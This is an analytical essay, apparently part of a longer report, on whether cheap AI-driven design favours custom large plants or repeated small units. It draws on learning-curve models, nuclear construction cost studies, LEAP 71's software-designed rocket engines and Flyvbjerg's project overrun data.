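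This is probably the best argument for custom design in the example, but the savings would have to be large. To match the standard plant's cost at a 5 percent learning rate, the custom plant needs to save another $86 million, nearly as much as the whole allowance on EIA's gas plant. Builders of standard plants could use the extra design hours too, although a design that has already been built several times has fewer unexpected problems left to find.

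### What a poor fit costs

The 5 percent for mismatch is the least certain number in the example, because mismatch varies so much from site to site. A gas turbine's power, for example, depends on the mass of air flowing through it, so it produces less where the air is hot, humid or thin. If a standard turbine loses 5 percent of its output at a high-altitude site, each kilowatt there costs 5.3 percent more. Equipment that cools the incoming air can recover some of the loss on hot days, but it would be little use in a cold climate.

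Cooling poses a harder choice for a vendor who wants a single design. EIA notes that a wet cooling tower generally costs less than an air-cooled condenser and lets the plant produce more power. But a wet tower needs a steady supply of water, so owners in the deserts of the southwestern United States often choose air cooling. The vendor can put air cooling in every plant, but then customers beside rivers pay for equipment they don't need. Or the vendor can use wet cooling and lose the desert customers, which leaves fewer plants to share the design cost.

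According to the formulas, with ten plants and a 5 percent learning rate, a standard design stays cheaper than custom designs until mismatch reaches about 23 percent at the original design cost, or 15 percent after that cost falls. Without learning, the limits are about 10 percent and just under 3 percent. When design is cheap, fit matters most in industries where builders learn little.

Cheap design can also help the standard plant by reducing mismatch. After the 90 percent fall in design costs, the original $10 million adaptation budget buys ten times as much engineering at each site. If the vendor spent it all and brought mismatch below 1.7 percent, the standard plant would be cheaper than the custom one even without learning. But the vendor can't change the critical systems, because that would require a new approval and result in another first-of-a-kind plant.

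### Small units against one large plant

Small units have to make up for a higher cost per unit of capacity, whatever the price of design. If cost rises with size to the power 0.65, ten small units cost about 2.2 times as much as one plant ten times their size. At a 20 percent learning rate, the cost of a new unit falls enough to close that gap by about the 12th unit, though the average takes about 36 units to catch up. At 5 percent, closing the gap takes some 50,000 units. EIA's gas turbine estimates show a similar gap. A plant with four 54-megawatt turbines costs $1,606 per kilowatt, compared with $836 for a single turbine about eight times as large, which corresponds to an exponent just under 0.7. The comparison is rough, because the small turbines derive from aircraft engines and the large one is a heavier industrial type. Estimates like these may also understate the cost of large projects.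 In the dam study that Locatelli cites, actual costs averaged 96 percent above the estimate, with a median of 27 percent, and overruns grew with the size of the dam.

### Costs outside the formulas

The formulas leave out tooling, spare parts, operator training and resale. Of these, only tooling clearly counts against standard units. The formulas also add no cost for a slow plant compared with a quick one that has the same bill.

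A factory needs molds, jigs and test rigs for each model it makes. The maker spreads their cost over the copies, as it does the cost of design, but cheap design labor does little to reduce it because the tools are physical. The cost per copy depends on how many the factory makes. The Department of Energy's reference solar farm uses large inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, from a factory that makes 250 a year. If tooling for a new model cost $10 million, it would add $40,000 to each inverter made in the first year. The same tooling cost would add $4 to each solar panel, because panels are made in much larger numbers. Custom builders can often avoid such costs by using general-purpose machines, which work more slowly.

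Spare parts are easier to provide for standard units, because a supplier can keep one stock for many owners. According to EIA, crews can replace whole sections of an aircraft-derived gas turbine with spare assemblies, depending on the terms of the service contract. A major overhaul then stops the turbine for less than a week, compared with more than two weeks for the larger industrial type. The owner of a one-off machine has to stock spares for it or wait for a workshop to make them.

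Training works in much the same way. Operators who know one standard plant can move to another with little preparation, and all the plants in the series can use one training simulator. AI could cheaply write the manuals and build the simulator for a custom plant, but the plant's operators would still need time to practice, and it couldn't hire anyone with experience at an identical plant.

A standard unit is also easier to resell. Another company can buy a used gas turbine of a common model, move it and find technicians who know it. A refinery designed for one supply of crude oil has few possible buyers, and moving it would take a lot of new engineering and construction. Lenders will probably want a higher return on such a plant, since they would recover less if the project failed. Cheap redesign would help a buyer adapt a custom plant to a new use, but the buyer would still have to pay for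 new vessels and pipework.

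## What repetition saves beyond design hours: evidence from nuclear construction

In the break-even formula, learning from repetition often matters more than the cost of design. Nuclear plants are the best-documented test of that learning, partly because the US government published itemized estimates of their construction cost during the 1970s and 1980s. The American record gives little reason to expect the tenth plant to cost less than the first.

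*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) compared the costs of 107 American plants, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. It estimated a learning rate of minus 115 percent, meaning that the cost of new capacity rose by about 115 percent with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity.

The researchers also looked separately at the four standard reactor designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed, because an average across all designs could hide savings within each one. Cost rose for all four, although international cost guidelines predict that it falls by 6 percent with each doubling of installed capacity beyond 8 gigawatts. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

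### Why the later plants cost more

These figures don't prove that copying raises cost, because safety rules multiplied while capacity grew. A learning curve that relates cost only to capacity can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of copying.

Plants with the same "standard design" also differed from one another. In the United States, a reactor vendor typically supplied the reactor and its steam equipment, while a separate firm, the architect-engineer, designed the rest of the plant. Two plants with the same reactor could therefore have different buildings and pipework. Eash-Gates and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may have contributed to the rising costs.

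But differences in design can't be the whole explanation, because the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, also became more expensive while its design stayed the same. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel crews installed per hour fell by about 40 percent, and the amount of concrete by about 50 percent. Productivity was falling in American construction generally, but five to six times faster on nuclear sites.

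After 1987, the cost of the containment building rose mainly because of a new design. In Westinghouse's AP1000, air flows between the steel shell and the concrete around it to cool the reactor in an emergency. Because the two layers no longer support each other, both have to be thicker, and the steel is five times as thick as before. Engineers wanted a simpler and safer plant, but the extra steel and labor raised the building's cost far more than the fall in productivity had. AI could have made the redesign much cheaper, but the building would still have needed the extra steel and labor.

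### Engineering is a small part of indirect cost

Indirect costs caused 72 percent of the increase in the cost of a plant with one standard Westinghouse reactor between 1976 and 1987. The items that grew most were engineering services at the contractor's home office, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. Cheap engineering could therefore have prevented only part of the increase, and even the home-office item includes purchasing, cost control and scheduling as well as design.

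*Quantifying Capital Cost Reduction Pathways for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (Bolisetti, Abou-Jaoude and colleagues, 2024) separates these items more clearly. This newer report, written for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimates the cost of two advanced plants. Both estimates assume the first plant goes well.

| Share of cost before interest | Four gas-cooled reactors, 1,056 MW in total | One sodium-cooled reactor, 311 MW |
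|---|---|---|
| Engineering services | 8% | 5% |
| Supervision in the factory and on site | 30% | 17% |
| Temporary structures, construction equipment and consumables | 8% | 5% |
| Materials, equipment, craft labor and first fuel | 51% | 66% |

Supervision costs almost four times as much as engineering in both columns. The team used the smaller plant's ratio to estimate engineering for the larger one, so the two columns aren't independent evidence of that ratio. The engineering figure covers only work that recurs at every plant and leaves out the original design and its certification, so a custom plant would spend a larger share on engineering than the table shows.

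Indirect costs, such as supervision and temporary buildings, grow the longer a project lasts. According to the last edition of the government's cost database, from 1988, these costs rose partly because of new safety rules and the industry's reactions to them. Designs kept changing, and engineers had too little time to finish their work before crews were ready to build. This led to rework, which means doing a job again because of an error, a late change or an unfinished design. Each change took engineering hours and kept supervisors and crews on site longer. Cheap engineering would directly reduce the cost of the engineering hours, but it would reduce the site costs only if it prevented the change.

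### Where building in series did lower costs

*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Rangel, 2015) examined plants in France and the United States. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, it found that standardization lowered costs in both countries and that design innovation raised them. Eash-Gates and colleagues found no other earlier study that measured the effect of standardizing the reactor model.

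This seems to conflict with a 2010 study by Grubler, which found that costs rose during the French program. Both findings can be true if costs fell within each series of reactors and rose when France moved to a new model. The minus 115 percent for the United States could similarly combine small savings from repetition with much larger cost increases from other changes.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two older American studies that tried to isolate the effect of experience. Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that cost and construction time both fell by 7 percent each time an architect-engineer doubled the number of plants it had built. The Energy Information Administration found that construction managers learned too, but the effect was statistically significant only where the owner managed construction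 itself. Outside contractors may have learned just as much and kept the savings.

South Korea is the usual example of success. Citing a 2016 study by Lovering and two coauthors, Bolisetti and colleagues report that construction costs there fell 63 percent from the first plant. They attribute the drop to a steady program of about two reactors every two years between 1995 and 2011. If the program built 16 reactors, the learning rate is about 22 percent, close to the figure for solar modules and well above the usual range for fission. Such a large drop should be checked, but this is difficult because, as Eash-Gates and colleagues note, independently verified cost data are largely missing for South Korea, China and Japan. Construction times are better documented, and since 1990 all three countries have built reactors faster than the global median.

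Recent evidence from China has a similar limitation. Alva Energy, which worked with two national laboratories and MIT, describes an analysis of every AP1000 built so far in China and the United States. The company reports that repeated builds can lower costs and shorten schedules under strong project management. Because the result depends on management, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from repeating the design.

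The same problem affects most comparisons between countries. In South Korea and China, one state-owned group often handles most of the design, purchasing and construction, while an American owner coordinates many separate firms. Forsyth and colleagues suggest that this integration is one reason for South Korea and China's better results. A country that repeats its designs usually also keeps the same organization, so national averages can't show which matters more.

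### A well-run plant and a median one

Forsyth and colleagues ask why two plants of the same type and size would differ in cost, rather than comparing successive plants. They start from two estimates in the government database for a 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987, one representing the best American projects of the time and the other the median. In 1987 dollars, the first plant costs $1.456 billion and takes 72 months to build, while the median plant costs $2.529 billion and takes 98 months. Including interest, the difference in cost is $1.31 billion.

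| Cause | Share of the extra cost | Share of the 26-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rework | 47.7% | 31.7% |
| Low productivity on site | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| Extra financing | 18.2% | Not applicable |
| Supply delays | 4.0% | 36.1% |

The totals come from the database, but the shares come from a model, not from counts of rework hours on a real project. The researchers assumed that workers at the median plant were 75 percent as productive as those at the well-run one, based on hours recorded at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2020 and 2021. They chose moderate skill levels for the architect-engineer and the construction contractors, which determined how much rework each caused. Finally, they set the rework from unfinished design at whatever level made the total match the database.

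That last step makes the result sensitive to the assumed productivity. In the model, unfinished design multiplies direct costs by 1.107. If workers at the median plant were 65 percent as productive instead of 75, a multiplier of only about 1.01 would produce the same total. Unfinished design would then add almost nothing to direct costs, and slow work on site would account for much more of the total.

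The model also assumes that rework means buying equipment again, which makes the median plant's factory equipment 29 percent more expensive than in the database. In the database, equipment costs only about 3 percent more at the median plant than at the well-run one. Indirect costs make up $791 million of the $1,073 million in extra construction cost, or 74 percent. This is close to the 72 percent that Eash-Gates and colleagues found for the rise in costs over time, but both figures come from the same database.

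Even so, the chain of events in the model is plausible. If a reactor vendor sends a factory a drawing with the wrong tolerances, the factory returns it and waits for a new one, the crew on site waits for the component, and the owner pays interest on a plant that isn't running. Correcting the drawing may cost less than any of these delays.

### How the Cost Reduction Tool treats design

The equations for rework and productivity come from Idaho National Laboratory's Cost Reduction Tool, a spreadsheet that Bolisetti and colleagues built for their 2024 report. A user enters the number of plants on order, the skill of the contractors, the share of the design completed before construction and about a dozen other settings. The tool starts from the cost of a first plant that goes well, adds the cost of any problems, and estimates how cost changes from plant to plant. All six of the tool's developers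 also worked on the paper by Forsyth and colleagues, so that paper's use of the tool is not an independent test of it.

For design completion, the tool uses a straight line:

increase in direct cost = k × (1 − share of design complete)

where k is 0.69 for the gas-cooled plant and 0.9 for the sodium-cooled one. Starting construction with half the design finished therefore adds about 35 or 45 percent to direct costs, apart from fuel. Starting with 90 percent finished adds 7 or 9 percent. The slopes rest partly on the team's judgment, and Bolisetti and colleagues warn against reading any of their estimates as absolute. But if they are even roughly right, an owner would gain a lot from waiting for the drawings, and cheap engineering would make the wait shorter.

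Cross-site standardization is the share of the design that stays the same from one site to the next. The tool normally assumes 70 percent, and it gives standardization two separate effects. One is on the cost of engineering:

engineering cost per plant = normal engineering cost × (1 − share standardized) ÷ 0.3

At 85 percent standardization, engineering costs half the normal amount, and at 100 percent it costs nothing, though that figure ignores site-specific work. Crews also save more labor and material as they gain experience repeating the work, and these savings grow with how much the plants have in common. If the plants shared only 35 percent of their design, crews would get half the normal savings from experience.

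If AI made engineering free, only the second effect would remain. The tool assumes the size of both effects instead of measuring them.

In one of the report's scenarios, the 13th plant in a series costs 26 percent as much as a troubled first plant built without other orders. Eliminating rework accounts for 30 percentage points of the fall, experience and standardization for 23, better labor productivity for 13, bulk orders for 5 and a more efficient supply chain for 4. Suppose a custom builder had a flawless design, skilled crews and reliable suppliers, but saved nothing through bulk orders or repeating a design. The custom plant would cost about 53 percent as much as the troubled first plant, or about twice as much as the 13th copy. This probably overstates the gap, because crews would carry over some experience from one design to another.

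### What a finished design can and can't prevent

Forsyth and colleagues attribute about 43 percent of the rework cost to the design and management team and 36 percent to unfinished design. Together these come to roughly $490 million, about a fifth of the median plant's construction cost. If AI prevented all of this rework, the owner would save more than the engineering itself typically costs.

AI could finish a custom plant's drawings, check them for clashes and work out the order of assembly before anyone pours concrete. Custom plants would gain more from this than copies would, because crews on earlier copies have already found most places where a pipe runs into a beam. This part of a custom plant's cost would then fall to the copy's level, but not below it.

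The saving is probably smaller than $490 million, though. Forsyth and colleagues attribute all the rework from unfinished design, about $226 million, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because it often required changes during construction in that period. A design complete on the first day would still have had to change. AI could revise the drawings overnight, but crews would have to tear out what they had already built. Owners also change their minds, and cheap redesign might encourage them to do so more often.

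Crews also lose time for reasons that have little to do with drawings. In a 1980 survey, workers on American nuclear sites reported losing about 24 hours a week, not counting rework. They lost 6.8 hours waiting for materials, 4.3 waiting for tools, 2.6 to inspection delays, about 8 to overcrowded work areas and conflicts between crews, and 2.3 to getting instructions. Planning tools like the one Westinghouse demonstrated for the AP1000 could plausibly recover part of the roughly 10 hours lost to crowding, crew conflicts and getting instructions, and some of the time spent waiting for materials. But an inexperienced welder would still need practice, and the AP1000's factory-built modules didn't solve the problem of slow work on site. At the two recent American AP1000 projects, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen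 times more slowly.

Suppliers need experience as well. In the Cost Reduction Tool, a plant made mostly of new components takes 12 months longer than one whose components have already been used in nuclear plants, and unskilled suppliers add up to 6 months more. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020) notes that after a long pause in construction, recent projects in member countries have served to rebuild the supply chain. A custom builder can avoid part of this delay by choosing proven components, but doing so limits how custom the plant can be.

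Some of the information a design needs has to come from the site. At Vogtle, contractors billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation, claiming that the owners had given them wrong and incomplete information about the ground. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest. Better software would not have prevented this without more test drilling. Standard plants face the same risk, since they also need foundations.

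A custom builder can keep some of the benefits of repetition by employing the same people. The architect-engineers in Komanoff's study achieved their 7 percent saving on plants that varied widely in design. If a stable team can still do that, repeating the design saves more in construction only if costs fall faster with experience in a standard series.

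## Faster redesign of small units

In nuclear construction, crews and suppliers mostly learn to build the same plant better. Makers of small products also learn by redesigning them, and can go through dozens of versions in the time it takes to build one reactor. AI could make redesign much faster, which is the main reason to think cheap engineering favors small units.

### The time one generation takes

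To learn from a new version of a product, a company has to design it, build it and test it:

generation time = design time + build time + test time

AI mainly shortens design time. Suppose a small unit takes 8 weeks to design, 3 to build and 1 to test, while a large plant takes 2 years to design, 5 to build and 1 to test. The table shows the effect of cutting design time by 90 percent.

| | Generation time before | Generation time after | Generations in ten years |
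|---|---|---|---|
| Small unit | 12 weeks | 4.8 weeks | From 43 to 108 |
| Large plant | 8 years | 6.2 years | From 1.25 to 1.6 |

The maker of the small unit now completes generations 2.5 times as fast, and the plant's builder only 1.3 times as fast. The builder saves far more time on each generation, 1.8 years compared with about seven weeks, but still can't finish two plants in a row within a decade.

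The figures are invented. The speedup depends on design's share of the total time rather than on size. Design takes two thirds of the small unit's generation and a quarter of the plant's, so even instant design would make the small unit's generations only three times as fast. A small product with slow tests would gain much less. For example, engineers might design a medical implant in weeks, but doctors may have to follow patients for years to find out whether it works.

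Companies can also try several designs of a small unit at once. A company can build ten variants of a pump and keep the best one, but would not do this with refineries. Cheap AI design labor lowers the cost of drawing each extra variant, so the number of attempts could rise by more than 2.5 times.

### From more attempts to lower cost

The value of the extra attempts depends on how often they succeed. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models technology improvement as trial and error.

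1. A product has n components, each with its own cost, and the product's cost is their sum. A component can be a part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room.
2. Components depend on one another. Changing one of them affects the cost of d components, counting itself.
3. At each attempt, a designer picks a component at random and draws new random costs for all d components that it affects.
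4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the designer keeps the change. Otherwise the old version stays.

In the simplest case, components don't affect one another (d = 1) and every new cost within a fixed range is equally likely. The chance that a random change is an improvement is then proportional to the current cost, so improvements become half as likely once the cost has halved. If each change affects three components, all three new costs have to be low at the same time, and halving the cost makes an improvement eight times less likely. In the long run,

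cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. This is the learning curve again, with attempts in place of units and 1/(γd) as the exponent b. The table uses γ = 1.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Fall in cost from 2.5 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
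| 2 | 29% | 37% |
| 3 | 21% | 26% |
| 6 | 11% | 14% |

A learning rate of about 20 percent, which is common in practice, corresponds to γd = 3. With that value, AI would eventually make the small unit in the example 26 percent cheaper than it would otherwise have been at the same date, and the large plant 8 percent cheaper.

The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a large product whose parts are only loosely connected can improve as much per attempt as a small one. But having more components lengthens an early period in which cost barely falls, and a plant that gets one attempt every six years might stay in that period for decades. In the model, small units therefore have an advantage mostly because they get more attempts.

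In real products, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can be improved by changing it or by changing another component that affects it, and it improves at the pace of whichever change is easiest. Eventually the slowest-improving component accounts for most of the cost and limits how fast the whole product improves. If there is only one such bottleneck, the product's cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. Engineers can speed up improvement by reducing the connections between components, and cheap design labor would give them more time to do this.

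The model's designer makes changes at random, so it is much less skilled than a real one. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the science and the earlier designs should do better. Design attempts are also hard to count, so researchers use production, spending or time as a substitute and disagree about which is best. An attempt may not require a prototype if the design can be simulated accurately.

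*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* provides some empirical support for the role of connections. It compares rates of improvement across technologies and concludes that interactions slow improvement. However, it covers how performance improves over time, not how cost falls with each attempt.

### Unit size, learning and diffusion

If small units get more chances to improve, their costs should fall faster. Wilson and colleagues tested this on a wide range of energy technologies, including power plants and energy-using products such as cars. They measured size by a unit's capacity or its cost, and compared size with several outcomes, one at a time.

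Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates. Unit sizes ranged from about a milliwatt to a gigawatt, and differences in size accounted for 33 percent of the variation in learning rates. The figure was the same whether learning was calculated per doubling of capacity or per doubling of the number of units. The reported significance level implies that the result for the number of units is based on only about 15 technologies.

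Technologies with cheaper units also spread faster, measured by the years they took to go from 1 to 50 percent of their market. This relationship is weaker, with unit cost accounting for 22 percent of the variation. Cars are an exception. They spread slowly for such a small product because they needed new roads and changed how people lived.

These are correlations across different technologies, so they can't show what would happen to one technology if its units became smaller. Solar panels and reactors differ in safety rules, profitability and political support as well as size. A company that shrank its reactor would still face most of the safety rules and might not learn any faster. Nuclear power spread despite a negative learning rate because governments supported it.

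The data also can't separate the effects of redesign from those of copying, because Wilson and colleagues didn't measure how often companies changed their products. Part of the fast learning among small units comes from making them in larger factories. For solar modules, a study that Wilson and colleagues cite attributes over a third of the fall in cost between 2001 and 2012 to larger factories. Faster design would do little to increase the savings from factory size.

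Another explanation has less to do with size. In Roberts's podcast *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, the researchers Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt attribute differences in how the costs of clean energy technologies change to two factors, the complexity of the design and the need for customization. Small units are usually simple and need little customization. But if Malhotra and Schmidt are right, a company that used AI to make a slightly different heat pump for every house might lose some of the learning that made heat pumps cheap.

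### Rocket engines designed by software

Rocket engines are a good test of how short a design generation can become. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has written software called Noyron that turns performance requirements, such as thrust, into a complete design that can be 3D printed. Noyron works from physics, engineering rules and the limits of the printing process, and it always produces the same design from the same inputs. People still do design work, but they do it once, in the software, and every engine design reuses it.

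The company fired its first engine in June 2024. Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), a note from the owner of the test site, confirms a long burn at a thrust of 5 kilonewtons, about half a ton of force. An aerospike engine of the same thrust followed. An aerospike lets the exhaust expand along a central spike instead of inside a bell-shaped nozzle, which keeps it efficient at every altitude but makes it hard to design and build. According to Fraunhofer ILT's *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine*, the engine fired successfully on the first attempt, though Fraunhofer took part in the project, so its account isn't independent.

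Tests of larger engines went less smoothly. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that two methane engines went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks. The one with a bell-shaped nozzle ran stably. The aerospike reached full pressure but had trouble starting, and the team fired it only once. Over 18 months, LEAP 71 had tested about one new engine a month, each deliberately different.

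The next aerospike has ten times the thrust. In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026), the customer, announced that a contractor had printed the engine on the first try and that testing would follow later in the year. According to the joint announcement with LEAP 71, Noyron generates designs in seconds or minutes, while printing this engine took 289 hours, or 12 days. Printed metal parts then need further work. For the first aerospike, one company removed loose powder, Fraunhofer heat-treated the metal, and a university team prepared the engine for the test stand. Even with design time close to zero, each generation still takes weeks, and only faster printing, finishing or testing could shorten that much further.

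A more conventional program takes far longer between versions. ESA's *Greta rocket engine completes first test campaign* describes a 5-kilonewton engine that ArianeGroup fired between July and November 2025. The company will test the next version at the end of 2027, about two years later. Greta's combustion chamber is also 3D-printed, so printing alone doesn't explain LEAP 71's speed. But the comparison overstates LEAP 71's advantage, because its monthly engines were experiments, while Greta's next version is a step toward a flight engine and uses parts from suppliers in three countries.

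Testing an engine for actual use takes longer than a single burn. The Exploration Company (2026), a European space company, needed seven weeks to complete 26 firings of a lunar lander engine, totaling 375 seconds. If the small unit in the earlier example needed seven weeks of testing instead of one, new generations would arrive only 1.7 times as fast after a 90 percent cut in design time. The Exploration Company has since licensed Noyron to design engine components. Every resulting design still has to go through the company's usual verification and tests, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*.

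Cheap designs can increase the amount of testing. LEAP 71 wants to fire a 2,000-kilonewton engine by 2029, and TCT's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks for 200kN aerospike & 2000kN bell-nozzle* reports that the company expects to run hundreds or even thousands of tests over four years. The software needs these results to correct its models.

None of this is close to mass production. The jet engine maker CFM delivered 1,800 of its LEAP engines (no connection to LEAP 71) in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Futuristic design or stability?*. Each of Aspire's engines takes 289 hours to print, so one printer running without a break could make 30 a year, and making 1,800 would take 60 printers, plus finishing and inspection. LEAP 71 has shown that software can produce new working designs quickly, but not yet what a thousand identical engines would cost or how long they would last.

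### Redesign and the savings of a frozen design

3D printing suits frequent redesign because it needs no product-specific molds, and changing the design mostly means changing a file. Most mass production relies on dedicated tools and practiced workers, and each redesign disrupts both.

The original learning curve depended on keeping the product the same. *A non-autonomous optimal control model of renewable energy production* recounts the engineer T. P. Wright's observation that the hours needed to make an airframe fell as more of the same type were built. Later researchers found that workers also forget when production stops. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* reports that workers learn mainly in assembly, where their tasks change when a part changes.

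Makers of small units can recover from a redesign much more easily than makers of large plants because they build enough copies to relearn the changed work quickly. Suppose a factory's labor per copy falls 20 percent each time its total output doubles. The 1,024th copy then takes about 11 percent of the labor of the first. If a redesign changes a tenth of the work, and workers must learn that tenth from the beginning, the next copy takes 83 percent more labor than it would have under the old design. By the 64th copy of the new version, the difference is about 15 percent. A factory that makes 100,000 units a year builds 64 copies in less than a day, but a company that builds ten reactors never builds that many.

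Tooling is harder to recover. Suppose that each time this factory switches to a new version, it pays $1 million for tools, changes at suppliers and an extra stock of spare parts. Each generation of the design makes the unit $5 cheaper. If the factory switched after every generation, it would pay almost $11 million a year once design became cheap. It does better to collect several improvements and introduce them together, although it loses some savings while they wait. The interval that costs the least overall is

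interval = √[2 × switching cost × generation time ÷ (saving per unit per generation × units per year)]

The factory should switch designs about every 50 weeks with 12-week generations and about every 32 weeks with 4.8-week generations. With the shorter generations, prototypes improve 2.5 times as fast, but the factory changes its product only 1.6 times as often and includes more improvements in each change. A factory can therefore freeze its production design to some extent while redesign continues quickly. Larger volumes also justify more frequent switches, and a factory making a million units a year should switch every 10 weeks.

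Solar manufacturers have long made continual changes to a product that buyers think of as standard. *Learning Curves in Prospective Life Cycle Assessment* tracks 11 characteristics of panels and their production. As total installed capacity grew, the silicon wafers and the glass became thinner, saws wasted less silicon, and the panels became more efficient.

The calculation assumes that a company can find every improvement by testing prototypes, but some weaknesses appear only after years of use, when thousands of copies are in service. CFM's LEAP engines, for instance, need more frequent repairs in hot, harsh environments such as the Middle East and India. The company redesigned parts of the turbine for the version that powers Boeing's 737 Max, and expects them to last twice as long in those conditions. AviationPros' *CFM International Announces FAA and EASA Certification for LEAP-1B Durability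 Kit Upgrades* reports that American and European regulators have approved the parts, but CFM doesn't expect to switch production over completely until early 2027. Designing the parts faster with AI would not have shortened the wait between approval and the full switch.

Repairing older copies can also take capacity away from building new ones. Airbus complained in 2026 that the engine maker Pratt & Whitney was putting resources into fixing engines already in service instead of supplying engines for new aircraft. A company that releases versions faster than it can discover their faults may have to repair several kinds of defective engine at once.

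### Whether a more capable AI learns more from each unit

The argument so far assumes that companies learn as much from each generation as they did before. A more capable AI might learn more by noticing things in the test data that human engineers would miss. Tom Davidson discussed this with a reader of an essay he co-wrote for the research group Forethought about how quickly AI and robots could expand industry. The reader expected a superintelligent AI to need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost, which would make the learning curve steeper.

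Davidson replied that the curve would probably keep its slope. If an AI learns ten times as much from each unit, n units teach it what 10n units would teach people:

cost = C₁ × (10n)⁻ᵇ = 10⁻ᵇ × C₁ × n⁻ᵇ

The factor 10⁻ᵇ is a one-time gain. At a learning rate of 20 percent, it makes every unit about 52 percent cheaper, but each further doubling of production cuts cost by the same 20 percent as before. The gain would still favor small units, because it is larger where learning is already fast. At the 4.3 percent learning rate that NETL uses for its coal gasification plant, the same AI would lower cost by only 14 percent.

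The reader wasn't convinced and asked Davidson to imagine ten-year-olds making robots. It seems unlikely that they would follow the same curve as Tesla and just need ten times as many robots to reach each price. Davidson suggested that the children would stop improving early on. He also pointed out that a steeper curve would require the AI's advantage over people to keep growing, from learning ten times as much per unit to more than a thousand times as much, and he saw no reason why it should.

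The reader answered that this happens whenever knowledge replaces trial and error. Modern engineers can calculate the loads on a rope bridge and build one that holds on the first try, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson agreed that better methods could bring gains this large. He thought the gains might come all at once, or gradually enough to look like a steeper curve.

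The model of McNerney and colleagues is consistent with both positions. An AI that makes more attempts of the same quality gets Davidson's one-time gain, and so does a company whose generations come 2.5 times as fast. But γ, the difficulty of improving a component, depends partly on the inventors' skill. If better judgment about what to try cut γd from 3 to 1.5, the curve would be steeper, with each doubling of attempts lowering cost by 37 percent instead of 21.

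The rope bridge is an awkward example for supporters of small units, though. Their main advantage is that companies can afford to try many versions, and an engineer who gets the bridge right the first time doesn't need them. The better AI becomes at predicting which designs will work, the less it matters that a large plant can be tried only once.

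## Simulated trials in place of built copies: the case for large custom plants

If AI can predict which designs will work, engineers could test many versions of a large plant in software and build only the last one. The plant would keep its economies of scale and its fit to the site, and its owner would not need to build a series of copies to learn from. This contradicts the best-known advice on large projects, which is to find a small unit and repeat it.

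That advice comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor emeritus at Oxford who has collected data on over-budget projects for decades. His first large project was a program that built 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal. *Four Ways to Scale Up* explains that the planners used only three basic designs, each for a different steepness of slope. Builders repeated these designs district by district, applied what they learned in each district to the next, and finished years early. Flyvbjerg concluded that modularity and speed decide whether a large project succeeds. He defines a module as a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another and only weakly on other units, which is broader than a factory-built section of a plant.

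### What the project database shows

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate made when their owners committed to them. A "modular native" is a building block that was modular from the start, such as a solar cell. The paper counts solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipeline projects as modular natives. On average, these projects went over budget by 12 percent, and all other types by 54 percent.

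| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Oil and gas | 116 | 31% | 20% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

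The comparison is weaker than it looks. There is no accepted measure of modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues sorted the project types by judgment. The four types they classed as modular are the four with the lowest overruns, so a large difference between the groups was close to guaranteed. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and roads, which count as non-modular, do almost as well as pipelines. More than half of the non-modular projects are IT projects, and without them the group's average overrun falls from 54 to 33 percent.

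The IT figure is also a reason to doubt that simulation will fix large plants. Programmers can run their product as often as they like before releasing it, but IT projects still overrun by 73 percent on average.

Owners probably care most about the extreme cases. Among modular projects that went over budget, those with twice the ratio of final to estimated cost are about six times rarer, according to the researchers' fitted curve. Among non-modular projects that went over budget, they are only about half as common, so one disaster can outweigh many ordinary projects. But the non-modular group includes 19 types, from roads to the Olympic Games, and mixing unlike projects can make extreme cases look more common. The researchers disagree and consider their grouping conservative.

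An overrun also measures the error in a cost forecast, not how expensive the plant is. Under the 0.6 scaling rule, a plant ten times as large costs about 40 percent as much per unit of capacity. If the budgets follow that rule, and the large plant overruns by 54 percent and the small one by 12, the large plant still costs 55 percent as much per unit of capacity. If the large plant instead overruns by 120 percent, as nuclear plants do, and the small one still by 12, the figure is 78 percent. The small plant would have to make up the difference through the savings that come from building the same design repeatedly.

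### Getting it right the first time

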